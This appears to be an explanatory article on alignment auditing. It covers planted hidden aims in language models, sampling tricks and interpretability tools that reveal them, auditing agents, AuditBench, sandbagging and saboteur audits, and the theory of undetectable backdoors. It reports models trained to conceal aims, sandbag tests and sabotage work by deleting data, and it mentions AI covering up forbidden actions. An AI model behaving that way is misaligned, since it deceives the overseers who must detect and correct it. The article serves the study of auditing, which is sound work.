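The third stage is consistent with the aim because one of the 52 flaws was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that faulty training might affect an AI's behaviour.

The researchers left five flaws out of the second stage. The replicated model exploited those too, although it had only read about them. A learned habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not explain this, so it makes sense to say the model has an aim.

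Before the third stage, the replicated model explained its habits when asked. For example, it attributed its odd way of writing probabilities to a bias in reward models. After that stage, it answered only that it found the format helpful.

### Asking, searching and looking inside

Questioning the model is the obvious way to look for a hidden aim. In the replication, however, the rate at which the model disclosed its aim fell almost to zero after the third stage, even when the questioner already knew the aim.

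Concealment training mostly covers the text the model writes as the assistant, so an auditor can prompt it to write as somebody else. In *user persona sampling*, the model writes the user's next message. In *third-person sampling*, it continues a text about an assistant with strange habits, starting from the words "The root cause of these behaviors is that". Marks and colleagues found information about the reward-model flaws in 1.2% of user persona samples and 11.4% of third-person samples.

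Even a low rate can be enough, because auditors can easily draw many samples. If 1.2% of samples reveal the aim, about 250 samples give a 95% chance of including at least one that does, by the calculation behind the rule of three. At a rate of 11.4%, about 25 samples are enough. The auditor must still recognise the revealing sample among the others.

Both methods essentially failed on the replicated model, with 100 samples each. The failure of third-person sampling reflects a real difference between the two models, but the failure of user persona sampling may not, since at a rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no revelation about 30% of the time.

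An auditor with access to the training data can also search it. *Semantic search* finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording. Someone who notices chocolate in a savoury recipe could search for reasons why an AI might add it, and find a document about reward models. The search is powerful here because the researchers had put the explanation into the data. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models, by contrast, grew out of a reward and could arise without any training document describing it.

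The third approach examines the model's *activations*, the numbers its neurons output while it processes text. Interpreting them one neuron at a time has been difficult because a neuron can help represent many concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

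A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, tries to separate these overlapping concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of *features*. Each feature $i$ is a direction $d_i$ in the space of activations, and the SAE rebuilds an activation $h$ by adding up features with strengths $f_i \ge 0$. Its training typically lowers a loss such as

$$L = \Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

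The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once.

Suppose a model has two neurons and its SAE has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first feature plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also twice the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the sparsity penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the first and $2\lambda$ for the second, so training favors explaining the activation with the third feature alone.

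Researchers then work out what a feature means by reading the passages where it is strongest. In the replicated model, one feature became active when the model cited populations, added decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. These behaviors have little in common apart from the hidden aim. The feature was also active on the documents from the first training stage, which suggests that the model had connected the behaviors with those documents.

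Before this training, that feature responded mostly to technical text such as chemistry, so a label based on the original Llama would have misled an auditor. The researchers also knew the hidden aim when they searched for the feature, and they aren't sure that finding it would have helped someone who didn't know the aim.

### Why it helps to know the answer

When an ordinary audit finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the auditors may have missed it. If researchers plant the aim themselves, they can count how often auditors find it. This is the audit's *power*, and it corresponds to the sensitivity of a sepsis alarm. The power determines how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 75% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance to

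$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.25}{0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.90} \approx 2.7\%$$

With an audit that finds only 13%, the chance is still 8.8% after a clean result.

Three successes out of four give only an imprecise estimate of power, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. Running more trials is difficult because the same people can't play again now that they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce.

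### Audits by AI agents

Researchers can have an AI agent repeat the same investigation from scratch many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and that solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick to their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

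If the attempts were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of just four agents was right. Many agents together did no better than this, so they probably tend to miss the aim for the same reasons, or correct answers get lost when their findings are combined. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result.

The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, the tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour.

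A result from one model may not carry over to others. AuditBench therefore has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model to conceal it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set:

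| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| The helper makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The helper supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing agent held | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

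An attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. This standard is generous, because a developer given the list would still have to find out which guess to believe.

The first three tools gave no advantage without the helper. The investigator could make the target continue a text, but in two thirds of its attempts it never did. The honesty tool made the results worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

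SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help with one that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the tools with a helper model found the same behaviour 15 times out of 16. In another model, SAE features pointed to programming contests, which were closely related to the model's habit of writing code that only passes the tests. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never found the habit.

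A model's training mattered as much as the auditing tools. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents about itself. The success rate was 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger concealment training. On that type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

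Audits have no single success rate that a developer can apply to a new model. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, while an aim that emerges over a long training run may be more diffuse. On the other hand, a model trained in good faith usually hasn't been trained to defeat auditors.

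### Mixing in harmless models

The original game had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI. Two were *sandbagging*, which means performing worse on tests than they could, and three were harmless but had distracting quirks.

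The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified one of five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two of five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

The auditors were better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

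A later audit with an easier task went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and two harmless ones. A human auditor then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

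The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but a few high scores barely change an average. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch a model that sabotages openly. But a score of three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and the models weren't trained to notice that they were being tested. The effect of such awareness is hard to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might fear.

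### From features to sentences

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a full explanation of neural networks by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), the team's Jack Lindsey explains why it changed course and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

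Auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models when they did.

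Fully explaining a model had also proved difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model's features got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, features generally did no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

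Some researchers still try to understand networks part by part. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large models are already readable. His preliminary estimate for one model was that about 90% of the neuron signals he examined have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Even with a correct label for every neuron, auditors would still have to find out which neurons together produce a hidden aim.

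The more practical tools include the *natural language autoencoder*, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains how it works. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the average error:

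$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. An auditor can read the result directly, without having to guess what a feature means.

The loss rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the user is a doctor" whenever a conversation is about medicine. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase indicates a medical conversation, and the loss falls even if none of the users is a doctor.

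*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had a monitoring model use explanations from a natural language autoencoder to score different accounts of the same activation. The true account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent accounts with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations were good for identifying an activation but poor for detecting false claims about it, which an audit needs to do.

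Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, the verbaliser, which explains a model's activations in words, gave explanations that were more useful for predicting what the model would do but contained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser to describe a range of possible activations. This keeps the gain in usefulness and slows the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested these autoencoders on auditing tasks, such as finding out whether a misleading hint had influenced a model. Every score improved early in training, but some later got worse.

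Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The experiments support this caution. A description can give an auditor a good idea to test, as the bottled-water hypothesis did, but it is weak evidence until another check confirms it.

### Planted flaws that no efficient test can find

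Better tools should make audits succeed more often, but there is a mathematical limit on what they can achieve against a dishonest trainer. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a *backdoor*, a secret way to change the model's decision by slightly altering an application. They prove that such a backdoor can be impossible to detect efficiently, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

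One version of the theorem applies to any classifier, but only when auditors can run the model without seeing inside it. Another applies even if auditors have all the parameters and the training data, but only for certain simple kinds of model. Both versions cover only efficient searches, so a search with unlimited time might succeed. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the proofs about ACAS Xu, which can take exponentially long to compute as networks grow.

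The theorem concerns a backdoor that somebody deliberately built around a secret key, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. Users noticed the flattery and the goblins within days or months. Some planted flaws can be found too, since three of the four teams found the one in Marks and colleagues' model. The theorem doesn't address accidental flaws, so it doesn't show that they are undetectable or that audits can find them all. The only evidence about them comes from experiments.

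If no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, an honest developer can't prove that its model is clean just by handing it over for inspection. A suspicious customer needs evidence about how the developer trained the model.

Cryptography offers a partial answer by letting the trainer prove that it ran the agreed learning rule correctly. The customer must also control or check the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can hide the strongest backdoors there. Producing this proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The method also works only if the customer has specified the training procedure. A bank that hires a company for its expertise and lets it choose the method has no agreed procedure to check the training against.
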